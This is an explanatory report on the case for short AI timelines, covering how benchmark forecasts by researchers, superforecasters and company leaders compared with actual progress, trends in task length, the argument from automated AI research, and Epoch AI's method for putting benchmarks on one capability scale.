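# Arguments for short AI timelines from benchmarks, task length and automated AI research

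## What a short timeline is and how the three arguments fit together

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all cognitive work at least as well as human experts. In AI forecasting, a timeline is a probability distribution over the date at which AI reaches some stated milestone, most often AGI. People with "short timelines" think AGI is close, usually meaning within about five years, though there is no fixed cutoff. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the policy research organisation RAND, counts leaders of AI companies among the credible forecasters who expect AGI in one to four years. *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines*, an essay of practical advice from late 2024, starts from a median date of 2027. Its author has since moved the median to the end of 2029.

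The case for short timelines rests mainly on three arguments. First, progress on AI benchmarks has tended to come sooner than forecasters expected, which suggests that AGI will too. Second, the length of the tasks that AI can complete on its own has grown exponentially, and after a few more years of such growth, AI might be able to do most professional work. Third, AI that could do AI research might develop the remaining capabilities itself, in which case the date to forecast is when AI research will be automated.

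### Benchmarks, agents and AI research

Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. Developers train a network by feeding it a huge number of examples, scoring its outputs and adjusting the numbers to improve the scores. Training computation is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. Systems have generally become more capable as training computation has grown and as researchers have found algorithms that get the same result from fewer operations. Forecasters multiply training computation by the gain in algorithmic efficiency to get what they call effective compute.

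A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare AI systems. One example is FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. A benchmark is saturated when the best systems all score near the top, so that the scores no longer distinguish them. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release.

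An agent is an AI system that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor or a browser. To fix a bug, it might read the code, change a few lines, run the tests, find that the change broke something else and try again. A system can know enough to pass almost any exam and still fail partway through such a task, so tests of agents provide different evidence from tests of knowledge.

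AI researchers try to make AI better by thinking of a change to an algorithm, writing the code for it, running an experiment on expensive chips and deciding from the result what to try next. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a mathematical model from a group of forecasters, divides the human labour in this work into coding and research taste, which is skill in choosing directions and experiments and in learning from the results. The group tracks a milestone for each. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines an Automated Coder as an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather give up its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines a Superhuman AI Researcher as, roughly, an AI that would leave a company better off with only automated researchers than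 with the best human researchers in the world and no AI.

Each definition is based on a forced choice, so neither requires AI to beat people at every part of the job. An AI could also meet either definition without being AGI, because a Superhuman AI Researcher, for example, might be a poor lawyer.

### Why the date moves with the definition

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in the autumn of 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They asked 1,714 of them when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and another 774 when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply. The combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations.

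An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so there should not be a 69-year gap, and Grace and colleagues call it surprising. They do not know the cause. People in the occupations group had first considered four specific jobs, from truck driver to AI researcher, which may have changed their sense of the difficulty, and they may have pictured more physical labour. Sarma and colleagues treat the later date as including economic deployment as well as ability. Some respondents may have read the question that way, although Grace and colleagues had told them to "think feasibility, not adoption". The form of the question also affected the answers. Respondents asked to name a year for a given probability gave the every-task milestone a 50% chance of arriving within 17 years. Among those asked to give a probability for a given year, the figure was 34 years.

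AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* covers a newer round of the survey, from 2024. The 2023 dates are less useful as forecasts than as evidence that the wording of a question can change the answers.

Forecasters who use the term AGI also mean different things by it. Sarma and colleagues define it as AI that does most economically valuable work at or above human level. *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines* defines it as AI that can do 95% of the remote labour that existed in 2022, so it need not do physical work. AI Futures Project uses a stricter threshold, "Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI", which has to be at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

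An AI might pass the remote-labour test years before the top-expert test, or only months before, and the length of that gap is itself part of the dispute. *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines* treats the choice of definition as unimportant because, once AI automates AI research, "basically every definition of AGI will be hit soon after", barring catastrophes or a coordinated slowdown. Anyone who doubts that has to be much more careful about which definition of AGI a forecast uses.

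### What a median leaves out

Forecasters usually sum up a timeline by its median, the date by which they give the milestone a 50% chance. In December 2025 Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project gave an Automated Coder a 10% chance by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085. The median is five years after the 10% date but more than fifty years before the 90% date. This lopsided shape makes sense because the milestone is near if present methods are enough, but nobody can say how long it would take to find a missing idea.

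Lifland's dates have since moved much earlier, and he and his colleagues now think that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027. Forecasters with early medians can also have a wide spread. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, from August 2026, Brendan Halstead's version of the model gave an Automated Coder a 70% chance by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this overconfident and cut the figures to 60% and 80%. So despite his short timelines, he still saw a 20% chance that even coding would not be automated by January 2035. Similarly, the 2023 researchers had a median of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but still gave a 10% chance of such machines by 2027.

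Timelines also depend on assumptions. Grace and colleagues asked for dates on the assumption that science continues "without major negative disruption". Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead forecast what will happen if AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so their dates don't account for any government effort to slow it. Someone who thinks such an effort is likely can accept their dates and still expect AGI later.

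### The three arguments

The argument from late forecasts has two premises:

1. AI has mostly reached given scores on benchmarks earlier than forecasters expected.
2. Forecasts of AGI come from similar people with similar habits of judgement, and so probably err in the same direction.

Therefore AGI will probably arrive earlier than those forecasts put it.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, gives a typical example of the first premise. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was more bullish than most of his fellow forecasters. By September 2026 the score was 94%. The second premise, which moves from test scores to AGI, is more doubtful, because a forecaster can be wrong about mathematics problems and right about everything else. Even if both premises hold, they support an earlier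 date for AGI without showing how much earlier, so a reader who moves from 2047 to 2040 has accepted the argument in full. The result also depends on whose forecasts are being corrected. Todd found that AI company leaders had been slightly too optimistic, so the same reasoning would move their forecasts of AGI later.

The argument from task length extends a trend:

1. The length of the tasks that AI agents can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need for them, has grown exponentially.
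2. It will keep growing at about the same pace, or faster, for several more years.
3. An agent that can complete tasks of weeks or months can do most of what professionals do at a computer.

Therefore AI will be at or near AGI within several years.

The research organisation METR makes the best-known measurements of this length, which it calls the time horizon. Unlike the record of forecasts, a trend in time horizons can be extrapolated to specific dates. Going from tasks that take an eight-hour day to tasks that take a working month, or about 170 hours, requires about 4.4 doublings. That would take a little over two years if the length doubles every six months, and nearly four and a half if it doubles once a year. It is harder to decide which time horizon to extrapolate to. Lifland and colleagues used time horizons for their own forecasts and came to see the method as having "huge weaknesses",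 partly because nobody knows which horizon corresponds even to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. This is a problem for the last premise, and would be even if the trend were perfectly smooth.

The argument from automated research aims at a nearer target:

1. AI will be able to do AI research within a few years, before it can do all other cognitive work.
2. Once AI does that research, AI will improve much faster.
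3. The faster progress will soon supply whatever abilities AI still lacks.

Therefore AGI will follow soon after automated AI research, and so within several years.

The order of events in the opening premise would have surprised many AI researchers in 2023. When Grace and colleagues asked researchers to name an occupation likely to be among the last that machines could take over, they chose computer and mathematical work more often than any other category. They also expected it to be 19 years before AI could research and write a high-quality machine-learning paper. But their judgments about which tasks are hard for AI have held up poorly. They expected AI to take 22 years to prove theorems fit for the top mathematics journals, and Todd notes that by October 2026 it had solved hundreds of open problems in mathematics.

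The speed-up is less certain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study that asked forecasters how likely AI was to make six years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, in two years. The median among experts in AI forecasting was 20%. Superforecasters, generalists with strong records of prediction, said 8%, rising to 18% for scenarios in which AI outperforms human researchers on month-long research projects. Even with the opening premise nearly assumed, the forecasters thought a threefold acceleration unlikely.

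The last premise is false if the missing abilities depend on slow feedback from the world. An AI learning to run a company may have to wait years to find out whether its strategy worked, however fast its algorithms improve.

### How the arguments depend on one another

The record of forecasts that proved too late is a reason not to defer to dates in the 2040s, but it doesn't support any other particular date. Task length provides a rate of progress to extrapolate. If AI research can be automated, that trend only has to reach AI that can do AI research, not AI that can do everything. Someone who accepts all three arguments can therefore extend the trend to that point and expect automated research to speed up the remaining progress. The original version of the AI Futures Project model had this structure. It used METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder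 would require, then estimated how quickly automated coding would lead to automated research taste and from there to AGI.

The argument from automated research can hold even if the other two fail. Suppose that forecasters have learnt from their mistakes and now overestimate progress as often as they underestimate it, and that time horizons stall at a few days. AI might still take over AI research, if people can cut that work into short pieces with results that are easy to check. But the argument would not tell us when. Lifland and colleagues now base their dates partly on how much AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies and how fast those companies' revenue grows. Without some evidence of this kind, the claim that AGI follows soon after automated research is compatible with automated research arriving in 2060. The claim supports a short timeline only when something else shows that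 automated research is near.

Now suppose instead that AI keeps reaching benchmark results sooner than forecast and time horizons keep doubling, but automated researchers speed up progress only a little because experiments have to wait for scarce chips. AGI can still arrive by the direct route, as agents become able to do one kind of work after another, but later than it would have with the lower bar. Whether it comes within five years depends on the doubling time and on how long a task an agent must be able to complete to count as AGI.

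The three arguments share a vulnerability, so their agreement supports short timelines less than it seems to. Benchmarks, and most tests of agents, consist of tasks that can be scored quickly, often automatically. Much of AI research can also be scored quickly, which is one reason to expect AI to master it early. If AI is improving much faster at this kind of work than at work whose results are vague or slow to appear, then the record of beaten forecasts and the growth in task length both overstate how fast AI is improving in general. The argument from automated research would be weaker too, because research taste is hard to score.

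## How AI progress has compared with forecasts

One argument for short timelines starts from the claim that AI has mostly reached given benchmark scores sooner than forecasters expected. Researchers and forecasters have recorded enough dated predictions since 2016 to check this claim.

A forecast for a fixed date, such as the best score on a test at the end of 2025, can turn out too high or too low. But if someone predicted in 2022 that AI would reach a milestone in 2030, events by 2026 could have shown that date to be too late, but not too early. Anyone who grades a batch of such milestone forecasts partway through will therefore find mostly underestimates of progress, even if the forecasters had no bias. Several of the best-known results have this problem to some degree.

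### What AI researchers expected in 2016 and 2022

In 2016 Katja Grace asked 352 AI researchers when AI would reach each of 32 milestones, from folding laundry to writing a high-school history essay. About seven years later, Alexander graded their median answers in *Through a Glass Darkly*. Six milestones had come earlier than the researchers expected, six had come later, and the essay had come in exactly the year they named. Only one result fell outside their 90% range. AI had not yet beaten the best human players of Angry Birds, which they had been nearly sure it would do by then. In 2023, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra and the journalist Kelsey Piper noticed that AI had been slower than these researchers expected at games and robotics, and faster at language and programming.

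Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022 with the same wording. When Alexander did his count, nine milestones had come early. None could have come late, because every median date in the new survey was 2024 or later, so the count is weaker evidence against the forecasts than it seems. The size of the misses is better evidence. The researchers had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of arriving so soon. ChatGPT came out three months after the survey closed and, in the opinion of Alexander's judges, reached five milestones that the researchers had placed four to ten years away. The researchers also gave future dates to things that AI had already done. Their median date for an AI beating a World Series of Poker champion was 2027, but one had done so in 2019.

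Researchers surveyed in 2022 forecast AI progress much less accurately than similar researchers surveyed in 2016. Alexander compared the two sets of answers and found that the median milestone had moved three years later in the six years between the surveys. Someone with a fixed view of when AI will write a good essay would have named the same year in both surveys, while someone who answered "about six years" each time because it sounded reasonable would have named a year six years later. The researchers were halfway between the two. If this explanation is right, the 2016 answers were partly lucky, because "about six years" happened to be correct in 2016 and was badly wrong in 2022.

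The researchers then moved their forecasts earlier. Grace and colleagues reported a date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, 13 years earlier than the answer from the year before. According to AI Impacts, the expected time to human-level performance fell by one to five decades, depending on the question. The forecasts still seem to have been too late, at least in mathematics. Todd cites the December 2024 survey, in which the median researcher expected AI to solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems (seven famous questions with a million-dollar prize for each) in about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

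That would be a miss of 28 years, the largest in the record, though not everyone shared the forecast. According to Sarma and colleagues, a quarter of the experts in a 2025 survey gave an 81% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem by 2040, while another quarter gave 30%. Todd was closer to the sceptics, having put the chance of AI solving one by December 2027 at 7%.

### Forecasting contests

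Surveys of researchers reach people who may never have thought about the question before, while contests attract people who like forecasting and know they will be scored.

In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, ran a contest with superforecasters on the platform Hypermind. It covered MATH, a benchmark of problems from high-school mathematics competitions, and MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions on many subjects. The best system had scored about 7% on MATH at the start of that year. The superforecasters predicted 13% by June 2022 and thought a score above 20% extremely unlikely. The actual score was 50%. They expected the MMLU score to rise from 44% to 57%, and it rose to 68%. These forecasts were for a fixed date, so the problem described above does not apply.

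Steinhardt had expected even slower progress on MATH than the superforecasters did. His 2022 forecasts for July 2023 were much better, apparently because he had learned from that miss. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution and the MMLU result at the 66th, so his median forecast was slightly too high for MATH and slightly too low for MMLU.

A larger and older set of questions gives a more mixed result. In 2019 Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, commissioned 111 questions on AI progress from Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, analysed the 69 that had a clear answer by June 2023, checking where each true value fell within the range that Metaculus had predicted. The forecasts showed no overall bias because their errors cancelled out. Benchmark scores rose faster than predicted,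 but computing power and the number of published papers grew more slowly. Forecasts of economic indicators were also a little high, by an amount that chance could explain.

Prieto has doubts about reading these results as a sign that AI advanced quickly on tests while the world took less notice than expected. Some of the questions on computing power concerned supercomputers that mostly run numerical simulations and have little to do with AI, and the number of papers in a half-year may depend on when conferences set their deadlines. Most of the questions also came due before or just after the release of ChatGPT. The finding about benchmarks is more reliable than the findings about computing power and papers.

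### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The largest comparison of experts with superforecasters began in 2022, when the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 of them to forecast 172 questions on AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By 2025, 38 of the questions had answers. Four of these were about what AI could do: the scores on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, a test of reading comprehension on long texts, and the date at which AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The probabilities that each group had given to the results come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

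| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Events given a 21.4% chance should happen about one time in five, so one of them happening doesn't show that the forecast was bad. If each figure is the chance of a result at least that good, an unbiased forecaster would average about 50% over many questions. By that standard the experts were too low, but not drastically for a sample of four, and they were nearly right on QuALITY. The superforecasters' 9.7% is harder to excuse. However, the four questions are not independent, because better language models were behind the results on all of them. A single mistake about language models in 2022 would have made a forecaster wrong on all four.

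The participants were too pessimistic about AI progress but too optimistic about climate technology, so a general distrust of new technology doesn't seem to explain their AI forecasts. The median expert expected green hydrogen to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024 and the median superforecaster expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, sixty times the actual figure of 0.01 million.

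Across the resolved questions, the superforecasters were nearly as accurate as experts answering within their own fields. But individuals in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but not enough to show an advantage over extending the trend. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that the questions suited these rules, because many concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly.

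Figures as low as 2.3% may come from overconfidence as well as bias. Carlini's *Forecasting AI 2025 update* describes an exercise in which he asked his readers for ranges they were 90% sure of. One question was what share of the other participants the best AI would outscore in a major programming contest. The ranges were so narrow and scattered that at most half of them can contain the answer, whatever it turns out to be in 2027. People who forecast like this will often be surprised, by slow progress as well as fast. Overconfidence may therefore explain why forecasters thought the real results so unlikely, but not why the results on MATH and MMLU kept landing above the forecasts.

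### The AI Digest survey for 2025

By the end of 2024, these misses were well known among people interested in AI forecasting. AI Digest, a publication on AI progress, then asked its readers and followers what AI would be able to do at the end of 2025, and 421 people answered. Epoch AI analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project in early 2026. The respondents were mostly junior people with some experience in AI. Half of them expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, so they were more likely than most people to be too optimistic about benchmarks.

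| Benchmark | Tasks | Best score at the end of 2024 | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine-learning problems (1 = human expert) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real problems in Python software | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Professional cybersecurity competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a computer desktop | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
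| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics problems | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

Two of the medians were almost exact, two were too low and one was too high. The largest error was on Cybench, where the median respondent expected the score to rise by 27 points and it rose by 47. Epoch AI read the reasons a few dozen people gave and suspects two causes. Some people argued that the benchmark was hard without looking at how fast scores were already rising. Others thought AI companies would be reluctant to report high scores on a test of hacking.

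The forecasters overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified. They had argued that companies were optimising their models for that test in particular, and that scores tend to rise quickly once they start to improve. Epoch AI finds both arguments sound and is slightly puzzled that the score stopped near 81%.

This is the best evidence that a well-informed group can forecast benchmarks a year ahead without a large bias. But OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, raising the best score on FrontierMath from 2% to 24%. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far*, AI Digest's interim check, looked separately at the forecasts made before the announcement. Their median for the end of 2025 was below o3's score at the end of 2024. Those respondents had expected less progress in a year than happened within weeks, so the accuracy of the 40% forecast depended heavily on people who answered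 after seeing o3.

Survey respondents who expected machines to outperform people at everything by 2030 gave higher forecasts for FrontierMath than those with longer timelines. Across the whole survey, respondents with longer timelines were slightly more accurate, but the difference could be due to chance.

### The AI 2027 scenario

Some forecasters had predicted faster progress than this. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario with many numerical predictions, in which AI takes over coding early in 2027 and is far beyond human ability by the end of that year. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own predictions in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* by estimating how fast each quantity had moved relative to the scenario. A pace of 100% means progress was on schedule, and 50% means it was taking twice as long.

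Their overall figure was about 65%. One reason it wasn't higher is that the scenario predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the middle of 2025, and the best actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI reached a valuation of $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than predicted. Its annualised revenue (current revenue scaled up to a full year) was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

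The figure depends heavily on the averaging method. Lifland and Kokotajlo grouped the predictions by category before averaging, which gave 58% to 66%. Without this grouping, the mean is 75% and the median is 84%, though they consider this the worse indicator. The result for time horizons varied even more, depending on the comparison. Progress ran at 104% of the pace in the forecasting model behind the scenario, but at only 66% of the pace on a graph the group had published that contained an error.

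Later data showed progress closer to the scenario's pace. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that AI agents had improved at coding faster than the three had expected over the previous three to five months. A preliminary reanalysis in July put overall progress at about 75% of the scenario's pace, and by August the range in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* was 70% to 90%. In November, Lifland and colleagues found that METR's estimate of how much AI was speeding up AI development at Anthropic was five months ahead of the scenario. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their forecasting model had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by then. METR's estimate is rough and covers a single quantity, so it does not overturn the grading of everything else. But it means that people who had been too bullish on most measures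 in 2025 were too cautious on the measure that matters most to their scenario.

Todd points out that the scenario described the course of events its authors found most likely, which was earlier than their median date. The most likely date normally falls before the median when a forecast has a long tail of slow outcomes. Reality should therefore run somewhat behind the scenario even if the forecast was good, so a pace of 65% doesn't by itself show that they forecast badly.

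### Forecasts for 2026

Cotra came third of the 421 people in the AI Digest survey. On 14 January 2026, she forecast the longest 50% time horizon that any AI would have on METR's software tasks at the end of the year. The record at the time was about five hours. Time horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year since 2019, which pointed to somewhat under 20 hours. She suspected the trend had recently sped up, so she set her median higher, at 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 and a 20% chance of more than about 40.

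In February METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, a new model from Anthropic, had a time horizon of about 12 hours. One more doubling would reach Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year, which was still ten months away. On 5 March, Cotra (2026) gave up on that forecast in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* and guessed that the time horizon at the end of the year would be over 100 hours.

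Cotra changed her mind well before the deadline, on noisy evidence. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the test contained few tasks long enough to challenge the model. Cotra put more weight on simpler facts. The test had 19 tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 could solve 14 of them at least some of the time. Agents had also written a web browser and a C compiler, which would take people weeks or months. Later results support her change of mind. According to Todd, most forecasters expected the 80% time horizon, a stricter measure, to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it reached that level in April.

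The superforecasters of 2021 and many of those who misjudged Cybench could have done better by extending the trend. Cotra did extend it and allowed for some acceleration, but the forecast was still too low because the trend itself had steepened. The same thing happened on a smaller scale with ForecastBench, a benchmark on which AI systems forecast real events. The trend line had AI matching superforecasters in about October 2026, but the Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* in July. That comparison is less reliable because the superforecasters had last submitted predictions in 2024, so the Institute had to extrapolate their performance.

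Todd's own forecasts, some of which he made for the Institute's panel of AI experts, also mostly underestimated progress. Besides his 32% for FrontierMath at the end of 2026, he had forecast 97% for 2030, a level that AI had nearly reached by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of hard programming problems, he predicted 23% by the end of 2026, but the score was already 53% at the end of 2025. He gives two reasons. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress of the previous year would last, so he forecast a rate between the fast trend and the slow one, and the fast trend continued. He had also been thinking in percentage points. When a score grows by a constant factor, going from 2% to 4% takes as long as going from 10% to 20%, so AI can seem to make no progress on a benchmark shortly before its score rises sharply.

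Experts underestimated progress on LiveCodeBench Pro. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers a survey that closed on 20 December 2025. The median expert expected a score of 14% on the hard problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% almost at once. A reader's comment under the post makes the error look smaller, because the hard set had only 15 problems. Four models had already solved one each, covering three different problems, so GPT-5.2's five correct answers added only two to the total that AI models had solved between them. The best single model needed only four more correct answers to reach the forecast for 2030.

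Some of the forecasts that Todd scored are for the end of 2026 or later, so the trap applies here too. Forecasts that AI has already beaten count as misses, but those that may prove too high still count as on track. For example, his own prediction that the leading AI companies' revenue would reach $225 billion at the end of 2026 may turn out too high. But the trap can't explain a miss as large as the one on FrontierMath, where the score three months before the deadline was nearly three times his forecast.

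### Who underestimated progress, on what and by how much

Superforecasters have the worst record on AI progress. Their 2021 forecasts for the MATH benchmark were far too low, and in the 2022 tournament they gave the outcomes that occurred less than half the probability that AI experts did. In Todd's scoring, they and the general public missed by the most. AI experts also expected slower progress than occurred, but their errors were smaller. The AI Digest respondents, who followed the field closely and mostly had short timelines, were about right on average for 2025.

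Leaders of AI companies are the main group who expected faster progress than occurred. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they said would happen in six months took between six and 18. He calls this slightly too optimistic, which fits the low end of that range but understates the error at the high end. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) found that, of five bold public predictions that had come due by September 2026, only the one about an olympiad gold medal was correct. The four misses included predictions that AI would write 90% of code and that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. But the site selects the most attention-grabbing predictions, and the most aggressive ones come due first, so its count is a poor guide to how such people forecast in general.

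The accuracy of forecasts has depended as much on the kind of question as on the forecaster. Forecasters have underestimated progress most consistently on benchmarks, especially in mathematics. More surprisingly, they have also underestimated revenue. Respondents to the AI Digest survey expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to be $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it reached $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from an outdated starting figure in the survey, but Epoch AI calculates that even with the correct one, the growth rates respondents had in mind would have produced at most about $19 billion. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed that in July. Even *AI 2027* put the largest AI company's revenue at only $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's annualised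 revenue was about $65 billion.

AI's other effects on the world have been closer to what forecasters expected, or smaller. Most forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there hasn't been one. The AI Digest respondents expected 2% of Americans to name computers and technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did. But they gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the chemical, biological and nuclear risk from its models to "high" during 2025, and it did.

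The errors are better measured in time than in percentage points, which depend on how close a benchmark is to saturation. On FrontierMath, AI was more than three years ahead of Todd's forecast, and on famous mathematics problems it seems to have been decades ahead of the median researcher's. Progress took 1.1 to 1.4 times as long as *AI 2027* predicted, according to the August grading, and up to three times as long as company leaders said. The first premise of the argument is therefore true of superforecasters, the public and most AI researchers, but on most measures it has been false of the people with the shortest timelines.

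## What forecasting errors on benchmarks imply for the date of AGI

A forecaster can be badly wrong about benchmarks and still be right about AGI. Inferring an error about AGI from errors about benchmarks requires assuming that the benchmark errors had a lasting cause and were not bad luck, that the same cause affects forecasts of AGI, and that benchmark scores track general ability.

### Bad luck or bias

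Dozens of benchmark forecasts have turned out too low, but the misses are not independent, and most may come from two surprises. The first was how good language models became in 2022 and 2023. The second was the arrival of reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024, which write out a long chain of thought before answering. Developers train these models largely by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training reinforces whatever led to correct answers. Two surprises in the same direction are only weak evidence that forecasters are biased, because unbiased forecasts would produce the same pattern half the time.

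The second surprise was also fairly small for anyone who followed the trend. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) extrapolated the trend in AI capabilities from the start of September 2024, which they deliberately chose as the worst moment to extrapolate from. Their forecast for the following year was only slightly too low. Forecasters who missed badly had probably expected less progress than the trend implied.

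The choice of benchmarks exaggerates the pattern too. Researchers like to build tests that current AI fails but the next few generations might pass, and a test on which scores don't improve for ten years attracts few forecasts. The milestones in the 2016 survey of AI researchers were chosen less selectively, and as many came later than forecast as came earlier.

Scores near zero hide progress, as Todd found with his own forecasts, and this cause of error, at least, seems to be lasting. Ho and colleagues think their statistical method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for the same reason.

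Forecasters can also correct their biases, and once they have, those biases are no longer a reason to change their AGI dates. The AI Digest respondents' forecasts for 2025 were about right on average. Some other forecasters still guessed too low in 2026. In May, traders on Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score by Dec 31*, a play-money prediction market on the hardest part of FrontierMath, gave a 4% chance to a score of 90% or more by the end of the year. OpenAI's new model scored 97.6% in September, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

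Some of that error may have come from flaws in the test rather than wrong expectations about AI. According to the changelog in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, Epoch AI corrected 12 of the 50 problems in June and removed another seven. If even a third of those 19 flawed problems had made the grader reject correct answers, a score of 90% would have been impossible on the old version.

### Rescaling an AGI forecast

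Suppose that at the start of 2023 a forecaster expected AI to pass three tests after two, four and six years. Her median date for AGI was the start of 2047, 24 years away. AI then passed the tests after one, two and three years, half the predicted times, so she halves the time to AGI as well. Her new median is the start of 2035, 12 years after she made the forecast.

This moves the date by 12 years on the strength of three tests, and other readings of the same record move it much less:

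| What she assumes | New median |
|---|---|
| Everything takes half the time she predicted | 2035 |
| Half of the 24 years is for abilities that tests don't measure, which she forecast correctly and which come after the others | 2041 |
| Everything comes two years early, her average error on the tests | 2045 |
| AI develops the untested abilities alongside the others, and they take the full 24 years | 2047 |

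Her errors grew with the length of the forecast, which favours halving over subtracting two years. But her longest test forecast was for six years, and she is applying the ratio to 24 years. The last row is the biggest problem for the argument, because if AGI needs several abilities and one develops much more slowly than the rest, AGI can't arrive until that one does, however early the others arrive.

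Halving also assumes that the three tests are typical. If they are just the first three out of ten that AI has passed, the ratio of one half holds only for the tests it passed fastest.

Shortening a forecaster's AGI timeline to correct for her benchmark misses also assumes that she hasn't already corrected it herself. In the 2022 survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2060, or 38 years away. Halving that wait gives 2041. A year later the researchers' median was 2047, so they had already moved two-thirds of the way to 2041. Halving the new wait to get 2035 would partly count the same misses twice.

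Rescaling changes short timelines much less. Someone who expects AGI in three years would move that date only 18 months earlier. Correcting by the record of *AI 2027* would instead move it four to 14 months later.

AGI has not arrived, so nobody can check directly whether AGI forecasts share the error seen in benchmark forecasts. The nearest evidence is that the size of the error has varied by subject. Forecasters predicted much slower progress in mathematics than occurred, but were about right on GDP. The mathematics record is the better guide if AGI means passing very hard tests, but the case for halving the forecast time to AGI is weaker if it means doing most of the work in the economy.

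### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The third assumption, that scores track general ability, is hard to examine one benchmark at a time because each test covers only a few years of progress. A weak model scores zero on FrontierMath, and a strong one gets nearly everything right on an old exam. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) puts many tests on one scale. Epoch AI uses the results of models that have taken both an easy test and a hard one to work out how much harder the second is. It can then compare an old model that took only the easy test with a new model that took only the hard one.

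The method, borrowed from educational testing, estimates a capability C for each model, and a difficulty D and a slope α for each benchmark. It chooses the values that best fit this equation to the known scores:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The benchmark's slope determines how quickly the score changes around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the example of two benchmarks with a difficulty of about 145. On ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles with a steep slope, the expected score rises from 25% for a model with a capability of 140 to 72% for a model at 150. On WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems with a shallow slope, it rises only from 39% to 59% over the same range.

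The equation also shows why low scores mislead people. On ARC-AGI, going from 2% to 20% takes about 12 points of capability, and going from 20% to 80% takes about 13, so similar progress looks much slower when scores are low.

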